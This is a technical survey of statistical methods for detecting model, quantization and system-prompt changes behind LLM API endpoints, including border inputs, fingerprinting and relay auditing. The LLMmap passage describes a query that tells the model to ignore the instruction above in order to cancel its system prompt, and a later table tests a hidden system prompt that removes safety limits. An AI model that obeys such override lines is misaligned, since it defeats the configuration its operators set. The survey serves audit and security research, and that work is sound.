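The choice of prompt makes little difference. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts on five open-weight models and altered copies of them. They scored each prompt by ROC AUC, which measures how well a test separates changed from unchanged cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The longest prompt, at 33 tokens, beat the shortest by about 0.01. They chose the prompt "x", which detected a single step of fine-tuning.

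Some changes don't affect the first token. For example, Chauvin and colleagues describe a provider that shortens answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They consider such changes rare. That is probably right for changes to the weights, although some models use only part of their weights for each token, and a change confined to the unused part wouldn't show. It is less clearly right for the rest of the served configuration. A new filter that blocks answers about explosives is unlikely to affect the reply to "x", and a new default temperature doesn't affect logprobs, which are calculated at a temperature of 1 whatever the setting. A configuration log should record both changes.

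A bigger obstacle is that most endpoints don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Many of OpenAI's newer models don't return them. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". The same user got some logprobs from GPT-5.1, though.

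### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that recovers much of this sensitivity from text alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice.

At temperature zero, most prompts get the same first token every time. A border input sometimes gets one token and sometimes another, because small variations between requests can change which is more probable. Even a slight change to the model is likely to make one of the tokens clearly more probable, and then the answers stop varying.

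An example with two tokens shows why the temperature has to be low. Suppose a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. The table gives that token's probability before and after the change.

| Temperature | If the tokens were tied | If the token already led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
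| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice the change with either prompt. At 0.001, a handful of samples from the tied prompt would reveal it, but no realistic number from the other prompt would.

### The phase transition

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They model a change as a small movement of the model's weights in some direction, h. Let vᵢ be the rate at which token i's score changes as the weights move. At temperature T, the detectability of the change is

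SNR² = Var(v) / T²

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and Var(v) is the variance of the rates across tokens, weighted by each token's probability at temperature T. (The paper has the same quantity in matrix form, hᵀJᵀΣJh / T², where J contains the rate for every weight and Σ depends on the token probabilities.) The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every token's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between tokens matter.

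This one number determines how well any test can do. If the tester takes n samples and the weights move a distance of s/√n, the best possible test misses the change with a probability that approaches

P(Z ≤ Q − s × SNR)

where Z is a standard normal variable and Q depends on the false-alarm rate. For a 5% false-alarm rate, Q is about 1.64. If SNR is zero, the test misses the change 95% of the time, so it does no better than random alarms. If s × SNR is 3.3, it misses only 5%.

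As the temperature falls toward zero, there are two possible outcomes:

- **One top token:** SNR² → 0. The leading token takes almost all of the probability, so the variance shrinks about as fast as e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. That is much faster than T² shrinks.
- **Two or more tied tokens:** SNR² → ∞. The tied tokens share the probability equally however low the temperature goes, so the variance settles at a fixed value while T² keeps shrinking. With two tied tokens, SNR² approaches (v₁ − v₂)² / 4T², so halving the temperature quadruples it.

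Chauvin and colleagues call this split a phase transition. The result for ties holds unless a change moves all the tied scores at exactly the same rate, and the researchers show that a change in a random direction has zero probability of doing so. The theorem doesn't depend on the particular weights, so a tester can use it on a closed model.

Chauvin and colleagues observed many exact ties between scores, though ties should never happen if scores can take any value. They attribute the ties to rounding and to variation between requests. The common 16-bit format bfloat16, for instance, can store numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so two slightly different scores can round to the same value.

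The theorem also describes temperatures that approach zero, but endpoints behave differently at exactly zero. The formula for token probabilities divides by T, so serving software has to treat zero as a special case, usually by picking the token with the highest score. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin plots how many requests it took to find a border input on 93 endpoints. The curves approach a limit as the temperature falls, but the curve for exactly zero doesn't match it, and Chauvin isn't sure why. One possibility is that sampling at a tiny temperature breaks exact ties at random, while software set to zero breaks them the same way each time. B3IT normally runs at zero, so the evidence that it works there comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

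### Finding border inputs

Since the tester can't see the scores, they have to find border inputs by trial and error. Chauvin and colleagues took short strings from the vocabularies of 11 public tokenizers. Most of these strings count as a single token, so they cost very little to send. They sent each string three times at temperature zero and kept those whose first output token varied. The tester then sends each border input 50 more times to build a reference sample.

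The choice of three samples per candidate is based on the expected number of requests needed to find a border input. When two tokens are equally likely, two samples differ half the time, and three samples include both tokens 75% of the time. If 1% of candidates are border inputs, and the tester moves on as soon as two answers differ, finding a border input takes an average of 400 requests with two samples per candidate, 399.3 with three, and about 456 with four. Three is therefore best, but it saves only two-thirds of a request over two. Four would be better only if more than 75% of candidates were border inputs.

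Chauvin and colleagues tried 20,000 prompts on each of nine open-weight models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or roughly 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. On most of the commercial endpoints they tested, the search for border inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests.

The tester has to repeat the search for each endpoint. If a prompt is a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another host's endpoint for the same model are 2.4 times those of other prompts. For endpoints that serve different models, the ratio is only 1.07, so the results of one search are nearly useless for another model.

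Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) criticise B3IT for this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* and point out that the tester may also need new border inputs after every change. Suppose a provider logs one change, then makes another a week later without logging it. The logged change will probably have broken the ties, so that each old border input now has one output token that is clearly the most likely. If the tester hasn't searched for new border inputs since then, the unlogged change could easily go unnoticed.

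Leshin and colleagues also compare first tokens but use the same prompts for every endpoint. They send 800 requests each time they sample an endpoint, while a routine B3IT check uses 15. A new search for border inputs would therefore usually take fewer requests than two of their samples.

Because border inputs are so specific, B3IT compares an endpoint with its own past. Log probability tracking normally does the same. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing the models behind black-box APIs, excludes both methods from its experiments because its audits must check endpoints against a trusted reference.

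### From three answers to an alarm

To check an endpoint, the tester sends the border inputs again. In its simplest form, B3IT raises an alarm if any token appears in the reference sample but not in the new one, or the other way round. Chauvin and colleagues derive limits on both kinds of error, assuming that the tied tokens are equally likely. If nothing has changed and k tokens are tied,

P(false alarm) ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

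where n₁ is the number of reference samples and n₂ the number of later ones. Each term limits the probability that one of the samples lacks at least one of the k tokens. If the set of tied tokens has changed,

P(missed change) ≤ p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂

where p₁ is the share of the old tied tokens that are still in the set, and p₂ is the share of the new set that was already there.

If a prompt has two tied tokens, A and B, 50 reference samples will almost certainly include both, since the probability of missing one is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in 560 trillion. But three later samples will all be the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. A tester who relied on this prompt alone would get a false alarm in a quarter of checks.

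Missed changes are a much smaller problem. If a change leaves A as the only top token, then p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1, so the probability of missing it is at most (1/2)⁵⁰. However, the rule does not detect a change that leaves both tokens possible and only makes one more common.

Three tied tokens make false alarms even more frequent. Three samples contain all three tokens only 22% of the time, so an unchanged endpoint would fail 78% of checks. (The formula gives an upper limit of 89%.) In practice, tied tokens may not be equally likely. If A normally comes up 90% of the time, three later samples will all be the same 73% of the time, even without a change.

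No other decision rule would remove this problem. After a change that leaves only A, the tester sees three As, but an unchanged endpoint with an even tie also returns three As one time in eight. Chauvin and colleagues prove that with n samples from each period, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for this kind of change must add up to at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 1/16 for three samples. To get below 1/16, the tester has to collect more answers. For a single prompt with an even tie between two tokens, eight later samples bring the false-alarm rate below 1%.

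### Why the method averages several prompts

Chauvin and colleagues use five border inputs with three later samples each. Adding prompts doesn't help if the tester keeps the simple rule, because the paper's pseudocode raises an alarm as soon as any prompt shows a mismatch. With five evenly tied pairs, that would happen by chance 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time.

The experiments used a more sensible test, which averaged the total variation distance between each prompt's reference and later samples over the five prompts and compared that average with a threshold. For each prompt, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's frequency.

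If the reference sample is evenly split between A and B, then AAB gives a distance of 0.17 and AAA gives 0.5. The average therefore depends on how many of the five prompts return the same token three times. The table gives the probabilities for an endpoint that hasn't changed.

| Prompts with three identical answers | Average distance | Probability of an average at least this high |
|---|---|---|
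| 1 | 0.23 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.1% |

If the tester raises an alarm only when at least four of the five prompts each return identical answers, the false-alarm rate falls from 25% to 1.6%. The test will still catch any change that breaks at least four of the five ties.

More samples from one prompt would also solve the false-alarm problem, since 15 samples from an evenly tied prompt would all agree by chance only 0.006% of the time. But the test would then depend on a single tie. A small change might leave those two tokens nearly tied, but it is much less likely to leave five different pairs nearly tied. Chauvin and colleagues found that five prompts sampled 10 times each did better than one prompt sampled 50 times. With their final settings, B3IT came close to log probability tracking in controlled tests and did much better than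 the other black-box methods.

### How often the search succeeds

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers tried to turn this reasoning off. If that didn't work, they asked for a small reasoning budget and used the first word of the reasoning itself.

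| Search | At least 1 border input | At least 5 border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts | 95 endpoints (73%) | 86 (66%) |
| 2,000 prompts | 99 (76%) | 90 (69%) |
| 2,000 prompts, including endpoints that always reason | 102 (78%) | 91 (69%) |

Doubling the number of prompts added only four endpoints, so most of the remaining ones probably have very few border inputs, if any. The method's standard settings use five border inputs, and about two-thirds of the endpoints had that many.

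In an earlier search on a different set of 93 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues tried up to 5,000 prompts on each but found at least one border input on only 53 (57%). Many of the endpoints where they found none served reasoning models, such as Qwen3-32B at several hosts.

The search couldn't start on two of the 131 endpoints. Both served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models through Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, which didn't return the reasoning. The first token the model generated was part of that hidden reasoning, so the tester never saw it. The first visible word comes after the reasoning, which can differ each time. If that word varies, the cause may be anywhere in the hidden text, so the variation isn't evidence of a near-tie at the first token.

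Two of the 131 endpoints were exceptions, but the sample left out any endpoint with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, and expensive models may well be harder to test. OpenAI doesn't let customers turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, although it does for GPT-6 Luna and some others. Anthropic returns an error if a customer tries to disable it for Claude Fable 5.1. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, so a tester can't set it to zero and loses the sensitivity that B3IT depends on.

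For models that reason, Leshin and colleagues discard the reasoning and compare the first token of the visible answer. Their larger samples make this workable, but the model has to reason before each of the 800 answers, and the tester normally pays for those reasoning tokens.

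## Which fingerprints register a changed configuration, and which only identify the model?

B3IT and log probability tracking are meant to detect any change. Many other published tests of AI services are meant only to identify which model is answering. For example, someone who pays a reseller for Claude wants to know that the answers don't come from a cheaper model. To check, a tester builds a fingerprint, a set of output statistics that differs between models, and compares it with the endpoint's outputs.

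A fingerprint meant to identify the model should stay the same when the provider edits the system prompt or lowers the temperature, since the customer is still getting the right model. But a configuration log should record both changes, and a fingerprint that doesn't react to them can't reveal that either entry is missing.

### Training a fingerprint to ignore the configuration

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a tool that identifies which model an application runs on, so that security testers can choose their attacks better. It sends the application eight queries, and a small neural network classifies the answers. The tool told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy.

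A good query, q, has two properties. The first is that different models answer it differently, so this average should be large:

E[d(v(q), v′(q))]

Here v and v′ are two model versions, and d measures how far apart their answers are. The second property is that one model answers it in much the same way in every configuration, so this average should be small:

E[d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q)))]

Here s and s′ are two configurations of the same model that differ in their system prompts, sampling settings or additions such as document retrieval. Someone checking a log would reverse the second requirement and look for queries that make this average large.

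Pasquini and colleagues tried to reduce the system prompt's effect on their fingerprints. They found that "Who created you?" works better than "What's your name?" because system prompts affect the answer less. They also ask for help with something harmful, since models tend to refuse in their own characteristic words whatever the system prompt. In one query, they added a line telling the model to ignore the instruction above, which raised accuracy by 4%. The line is meant to cancel the system prompt, which is one of the main things a configuration log describes.

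LLMmap's classifier was trained on simulated applications with varied sampling settings and a pool of 60 system prompts. A second version, which can add new models without retraining, was trained to produce similar fingerprints for any two applications running the same model. The training therefore penalised any difference between fingerprints that came from the configuration.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

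*KBF* ("knowledge boundary as fingerprint"), first released in May 2026, describes a test that uses factual questions to get stable results. Most models agree on common facts, and a model's answer to a very obscure question may vary from one request to the next. The test uses questions between these extremes, which one model keeps answering the same way while others often answer differently. For GPT-5.4, one such question was the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer was 126 °C. The answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as the model repeats it.

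In an experiment with four models, each model repeated its own answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other three models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

To build a KBF fingerprint, the tester has the reference model propose questions, asks each one again under different settings, and discards any whose answer changes. B3IT instead keeps only the prompts whose answers change. KBF also allows for small differences; for example, a boiling point within 3 °C of the stored one counts as a match.

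The tester then asks the reference model all the remaining questions once more, to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers changed on 1.3% of 224 questions. The tester takes a 99% upper confidence limit on that rate, about 4.4% here, and raises an alarm only if the endpoint has more mismatches than a 4.4% rate would plausibly produce. At a 5% significance level, an alarm requires at least 16 mismatches out of 224, or 7%. A new system prompt that altered one answer in twenty would usually go unnoticed.

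KBF identifies models very well. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the named model or in the same price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged endpoints. It also raised no alarm in four checks made through coding agents, one of which adds about 30 KB of its own instructions. But it flagged none of nine hosts that served quantized models, even though a configuration log would normally have to record quantization.

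Part of this insensitivity comes from the decision rule. McNemar's test, applied to the same answers, compares how many questions switched from match to mismatch with how many switched the other way. It found that three of five GLM-4.7 hosts and one of four DeepSeek-V3.2 hosts differed from the full-precision reference. With nine tests, the weakest of these results (p = 0.035) could easily be chance, but the strongest (p = 0.00006) could not. A tester who already has KBF answers can therefore learn more about the configuration by comparing them question by question, although the hosts may have differed in more than precision.

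### Distributional fingerprint auditing

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use much simpler questions. When a language model has to pick a random number, it picks some numbers more often than others, and which ones it favours differs from model to model. Their method, distributional fingerprint auditing, measures biases of this kind with five prompts, three in English and two in Chinese. In each, the model chooses from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The method is for auditing relays, services that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models.

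The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API. Software sorts each answer into one of the options, or into an extra category if it fits none. To audit a relay, the tester sends each prompt 50 times, 250 requests in total, and sorts those answers the same way.

A separate chi-squared test for each prompt, such as one asking for a colour, then compares the answer counts with those expected if both endpoints had the same probability of giving each answer.

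| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 1,000 answers | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Relay, 50 answers | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Expected from the relay if nothing differs | 29.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

For each of the six observed counts, the tester squares its distance from the expected count and divides by the expected count. The six results add up to 9.3. With three options, chance produces a total at least this high 0.94% of the time, so the p-value is 0.0094. (The calculation is unreliable for rare answers. An option that comes up 1% of the time has an expected count of only half an answer in 50, and a permutation test would be safer there.)

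The tester now has five p-values and needs one verdict. A plain average would bury one strong result under four weak ones. The Cauchy combination test transforms the p-values before averaging them:

T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

p = ½ − arctan(T) / π

J is the number of prompts. The transformation turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0, 0.0094 into about 34, and 0.0001 into more than 3,000, so small p-values dominate the average. If the colour prompt gives 0.0094 and the other four give 0.5, T is 6.8 and the combined p-value is 0.047, just low enough for an alarm at 5%.

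The second formula works because, if nothing differs, each transformed value follows a Cauchy distribution, and the average of independent Cauchy values follows the same distribution. Large values of T remain about as rare as the formula implies even when the prompts' results are correlated, for example because the requests went to the same server.

High p-values count against an alarm. If the other four prompts had given 0.9 instead of 0.5, the combined p-value would have been 0.07. In the extreme case, the published pseudocode assigns a p-value of exactly 1 to a prompt on which both endpoints always give the same answer, and the transformation maps 1 to minus infinity. One such prompt would cancel any evidence from the other four, so a tester should leave it out of the average.

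Miao and colleagues tested 16 models from ten families. They paired each model, as the one the relay claimed to serve, with each of the other 15 as its secret replacement, and audited each of the 240 pairs 1,000 times. When the relay served the model it claimed to serve, the combined p-value averaged between 0.5 and 0.6. When it served a replacement, the average was mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average of 0.005. For the four models the researchers studied more closely, the verdict was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

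### Which model, and for what share of requests?

After an alarm, the tester can estimate which model the relay is using instead, provided they have fingerprints of the candidates. Let θ₀ⱼ(z) be the probability that the claimed model chooses option z on prompt j, and let θₛⱼ(z) be the same probability for candidate s. If the relay sends a share w of its requests to the candidate, the log-likelihood of the observed counts, nⱼ(z), is

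ℓ(s, w) = Σⱼ Σ_z nⱼ(z) log[(1 − w) θ₀ⱼ(z) + w θₛⱼ(z)]

The estimate is the candidate and share that together make this sum largest. To find a full replacement, the tester sets w to 1 and compares only the candidates.

In the colour example, the claimed model chooses blue 60% of the time, red 30% and green 10%. Suppose a candidate chooses blue 20% of the time, red 50% and green 30%. An equal mixture would give 40%, 40% and 20%, exactly the proportions in the relay's 50 answers, so the candidate's estimated share is one half. Another candidate might fit this prompt equally well with a different share, but it is unlikely to fit all five prompts.

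Miao and colleagues checked the estimates by drawing simulated answers from their stored fingerprints. The method identified the right replacement 98% of the time with five answers per prompt and 99.9% with ten. Estimating the share takes more data. For an equal mixture, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200.

The true replacement was always among the candidates in these simulations. If a provider has changed its system prompt instead, the formula will usually still return a model, the one with the closest preferences. A tester checking a log could instead use the provider's earlier logged configurations as candidates, if they had fingerprinted each one at the time. The estimate could then show that the provider had returned to an old configuration, or how far a gradual rollout had progressed.

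### When the model stays the same

Miao and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for checking logs, although their aim was to find a weakness. They kept the right model behind the endpoint and changed only its configuration, in 26 ways. They tested all 26 changes on GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash, but only the 13 that didn't involve temperature or similar settings on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They ran 100 audits for each model and change.

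Even small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, set off alarms. Claude was the steadiest of the four models, with alarms in at most 31% of audits after any minor change. DeepSeek failed at least 99% of its audits after every moderate change, such as an instruction to answer in JSON. After the largest changes, such as giving the model a persona or telling it to prefer the last option, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit and GLM-5.3 failed at least 94%.

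Sensitivity to the system prompt is a fault in relay auditing. A relay might add "You are a helpful assistant" to each request and pass it to exactly the model the customer paid for, and the test could still suggest fraud. In a check of a configuration log, the same result would be a correct detection, because the added sentence changes the system prompt.

However, Claude and DeepSeek passed every audit under some of the large changes, so passing is weak evidence that the configuration stayed the same. A tester could probably detect more changes by choosing prompts more carefully, for example by trying many prompts on an open-weight model under different system prompts and keeping those whose answers shift the most.

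### Ranking answers against a local copy

Zhu, Ye and colleagues use more information about the reference in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (ICLR 2026). Their test requires the tester to run a trusted copy of the model. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the tester collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy.

The local copy then provides a score for every answer. At each step it ranks all possible next tokens by probability, so the likeliest token has rank 1. The score is based on the logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, and a high score means that the answer contains tokens the local copy would rarely produce. The tester calculates where the endpoint's score falls among the local ones:

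r = (local scores below it + U × local scores equal to it) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 80 of the local answers score lower and none score the same, r is 0.80. If the endpoint serves the same model in the same configuration, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A quantized model would tend to choose tokens that the original ranks lower, which would push r towards 1.

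To see whether the 100 values are evenly spread, the tester sorts them and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of prompts, and rᵢ is the i-th smallest value. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that value would be if the values were perfectly evenly spaced, so ω² grows as they bunch together.

The table shows results from an earlier version of the paper (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), in which both tests used 100 requests to the endpoint. The researchers varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. A test with an average near 1 would catch the change even when it affected few requests.

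| Change | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B in 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B in 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models in 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden system prompt that removes safety limits (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank-based test registers some configuration changes, since it reacts strongly to a drastic new system prompt. It is less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on an API run by Hugging Face, the MMD test detected a difference every time and the rank-based test only 19% of the time. A missing space at the start of each answer seems to have caused the gap, since restoring it lowered the MMD test's detection rate to 21%. Zhu and colleagues count this lower sensitivity as an advantage of their rank-based test. A tester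 checking a log might prefer the MMD test, because the missing space was probably a difference in the serving software.

Because the test needs a local copy, it only works on open-weight models unless the provider runs it. But if the log gives the weights and the full system prompt, a tester can set up the local copy exactly as the log describes. An alarm then means that the endpoint doesn't match its latest log entry, which is more informative than learning that it has changed since last week.

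### Tests aimed at the system prompt

In 2025, Levin and colleagues published Prompt Detective, a method for testing whether a service uses a particular system prompt, perhaps one copied from a competitor. In *Don't Change My View* (2025), Kröger and Barkett adapted it to monitor one service over time, in case the provider starts steering the service's answers towards an ideology.

The tester asks a few questions many times in each of two periods. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tester averages the vectors from each period and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A permutation test, which shuffles the answers to each question between the two periods, shows whether that similarity is lower than chance would explain.

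Kröger and Barkett tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with five questions per experiment. Some of the altered system prompts gave the model a religious belief. Others gave it a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the theory. The questions for these prompts were only about politics in general. The test detected 407 of 417 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons where the prompt had not changed. It also detected a religious addition to Grok 4's long, published system prompt in all 37 attempts, though every attempt used the same addition.

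Levin and colleagues found that even a typing error in a system prompt could produce a detectable shift. Kröger and Barkett list this sensitivity as a limitation, because correcting a typing error has nothing to do with ideology. The same sensitivity is an advantage if a log has to reproduce the system prompt word for word.

Prompt Detective can't attribute a shift in the answers to the system prompt alone, since new weights could cause the same shift. It also compares only averages, so it could miss a change that shifts the answers to two questions in opposite directions, or one that makes the answers more varied without moving their average.

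*AgentProv* uses a cheaper test that ignores the answers and checks the number of input tokens, which many APIs report. The tester sends a short message, counts its tokens with the model's public tokenizer and standard template, and compares the two numbers. If the API always reports seven more than expected, the provider has probably added text. A tester without the tokenizer could still send the same message every day and watch for a change in the reported count. Neither method detects an edit that leaves the token count the same, and both rely on the provider to include the hidden text in the count it reports.

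### Tool choice

AgentProv's main test is for agents, models that act through tools such as calendars or email programs. Some services return only the name of the chosen tool and its inputs, so a test based on text has nothing to compare. In each of 20 tasks, AgentProv offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as `create_event`, `schedule_meeting` and `add_event`, and records which one it picks. The tools appear in random order, and their descriptions are equally long. The test also has categories for choosing no tool and for making a badly formed request.

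An audit takes 1,000 requests, 50 for each task. A permutation test with the exact-match MMD then compares the choices with those of a reference. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. The results don't seem to depend on familiar tool names, because in an experiment with 12 models, AgentProv still distinguished every pair after random strings replaced the names.

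Like KBF, the method is meant to be stable. Both papers measured how often rival tests raise an alarm when the configuration changes but the weights do not. They count these as false alarms, but someone checking a log would count them as detections. Gao and colleagues developed the MMD test in the table.

| Experiment | Test | Alarms with nothing changed | Alarms with only the configuration changed |
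|---|---|---|---|
| *KBF* | KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 |
| *KBF* | LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 |
| *KBF* | MMD | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 |
| *AgentProv* | AgentProv | 0 of 36 | 1 of 15 |
| *AgentProv* | Rank-based | 2 of 36 | 8 of 15 |
| *AgentProv* | MMD | 0 of 36 | 10 of 15 |

*KBF* changed the configurations of five models by combining different system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. *AgentProv* changed only the system prompt, on five small models, and even a prompt consisting of a single space set off the MMD test on three of them. A tester checking a configuration log would want few alarms in the third column and many in the fourth, and by that standard the MMD test is clearly the best of the five. LLMmap does poorly for either purpose here, because it often named the wrong model even when nothing had changed.

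AgentProv responds to some configuration changes. Instructions from an agent framework triggered it on two of six models. It also detected 4-bit quantization of Llama-3.1 8B, but not of Qwen2.5 7B, and it missed 8-bit quantization of both.

A stable test can still help someone check a log if they run it alongside a sensitive one. If the MMD test flags a change and KBF does not, a completely different model is unlikely, so the tester can start by looking for a log entry about the system prompt, sampling settings or numerical precision.

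## How small a change can the tests detect, and what does testing cost?

When a test finds no change, the tester needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Researchers measure this by altering an open-weight model and checking whether the test detects the change. Most studies try only a few alterations, such as one or two kinds of quantization, which is too few to show how small a change a test can detect. Chauvin and colleagues therefore built TinyChange, a benchmark that applies each kind of alteration in smaller and smaller amounts.

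### The TinyChange benchmark

TinyChange produces 58 altered copies of a model on five scales. Each step along a scale doubles the size of the alteration.

| Scale | What happens to the model | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All weights train on one conversation per step | 1 step | 512 steps |
| LoRA fine-tuning | A small addition to the weights trains instead | 1 step | 512 steps |
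| Pruning by size | The smallest weights become zero | 1 in 1,024 | All |
| Random pruning | Randomly chosen weights become zero | 1 in 1,024 | All |
| Noise | Every weight moves by a random amount | 0.00003 (standard deviation) | 1 |

The training conversations are real exchanges between users and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues expected training on them to change a model's outputs only a little, because they resemble what such models already write. A good score on the benchmark shows that a test is sensitive to small changes in the weights. It is little evidence that the test can detect the other changes a configuration log covers, because the benchmark includes no quantized copies or system prompt changes.

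Each test's score is its ROC AUC, averaged over all the copies and models. The AUC is the probability that a comparison with a real change gives a higher result than one without. It is calculated from 1,000 runs on two samples from the original model and 1,000 runs on the original against each altered copy. An average of 0.9 could mean that a test separates 80% of the copies perfectly and does no better than chance on the other 20%, so the score depends heavily on how many nearly identical copies the benchmark includes. The AUC also covers every threshold, including loose ones that nobody would use for hourly testing, so a test with an AUC of 0.9 can still have low power at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

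### Log probabilities against two older methods

In the study that introduced log probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 altered copies of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with Gao and colleagues' MMD test and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. Every comparison used ten answers per prompt from each version of the model.

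| Test | Average AUC | 95% confidence interval | Tokens per comparison | Listed cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | 48 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | 220,000 | $332 |
| MMD | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | 49,000 | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so five models are too few to tell which of the two detects more. The MMD test clearly detects less than either on changes this small. On the pruning scales, it reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half of the model's weights were removed. The algebra questions reached it with one weight in 16 removed, and log probability tracking with one in 1,024, the smallest amount in the benchmark.

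The yearly costs are for "hourly sampling" at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They cover one answer per prompt per hour, which is less than a complete test. For log probability tracking, $0.14 a year buys one request per hour, so the tester needs ten hours to collect ten new responses. Collecting ten new answers per prompt every hour would raise the yearly costs to about $1.40 for log probability tracking, $3,300 for the algebra questions and $1,500 for the MMD test.

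Even much smaller bills can end a project. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, whose developer ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Why LoRA changes are harder to detect

All three tests had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices, which limits its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change the original matrix. TinyChange uses rank 8 and applies LoRA only to the attention layers.

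Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B.

| Training steps | LoRA | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 | 3,000 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 | 1,400 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 | 250 |

It took 256 steps of LoRA to move the model about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

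They explain the gap by the limit on rank. Any update matrix A has a list of singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give its strength in each independent direction. Its overall size is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). The closest matrix of rank k keeps only the first k of these values, so its size is

‖Aₖ‖ = √(σ₁² + … + σₖ²)

This is smaller than the size of A whenever any dropped value is above zero. If LoRA nearly finds this best approximation, its updates must also be smaller.

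The argument correctly predicts the direction of the difference but can't explain a factor of 3,000. The best rank-8 approximation of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix keeps at least √(8/1000), or about 9%, of the original size, so the rank limit shrinks the update by a factor of about 11 at most. The layers that LoRA didn't change widen the gap further, but probably not by nearly enough to explain the rest.

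The main cause is more likely the learning rate, which was the same very low value for both methods. One of LoRA's two thin matrices normally starts at zero, so their product grows slowly at first. This slow start would also explain why the ratio falls as training goes on. Developers usually train LoRA with a much higher learning rate than for ordinary fine-tuning, so real LoRA updates may well be easier to detect than the ones in the benchmark.

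### The same benchmark without log probabilities

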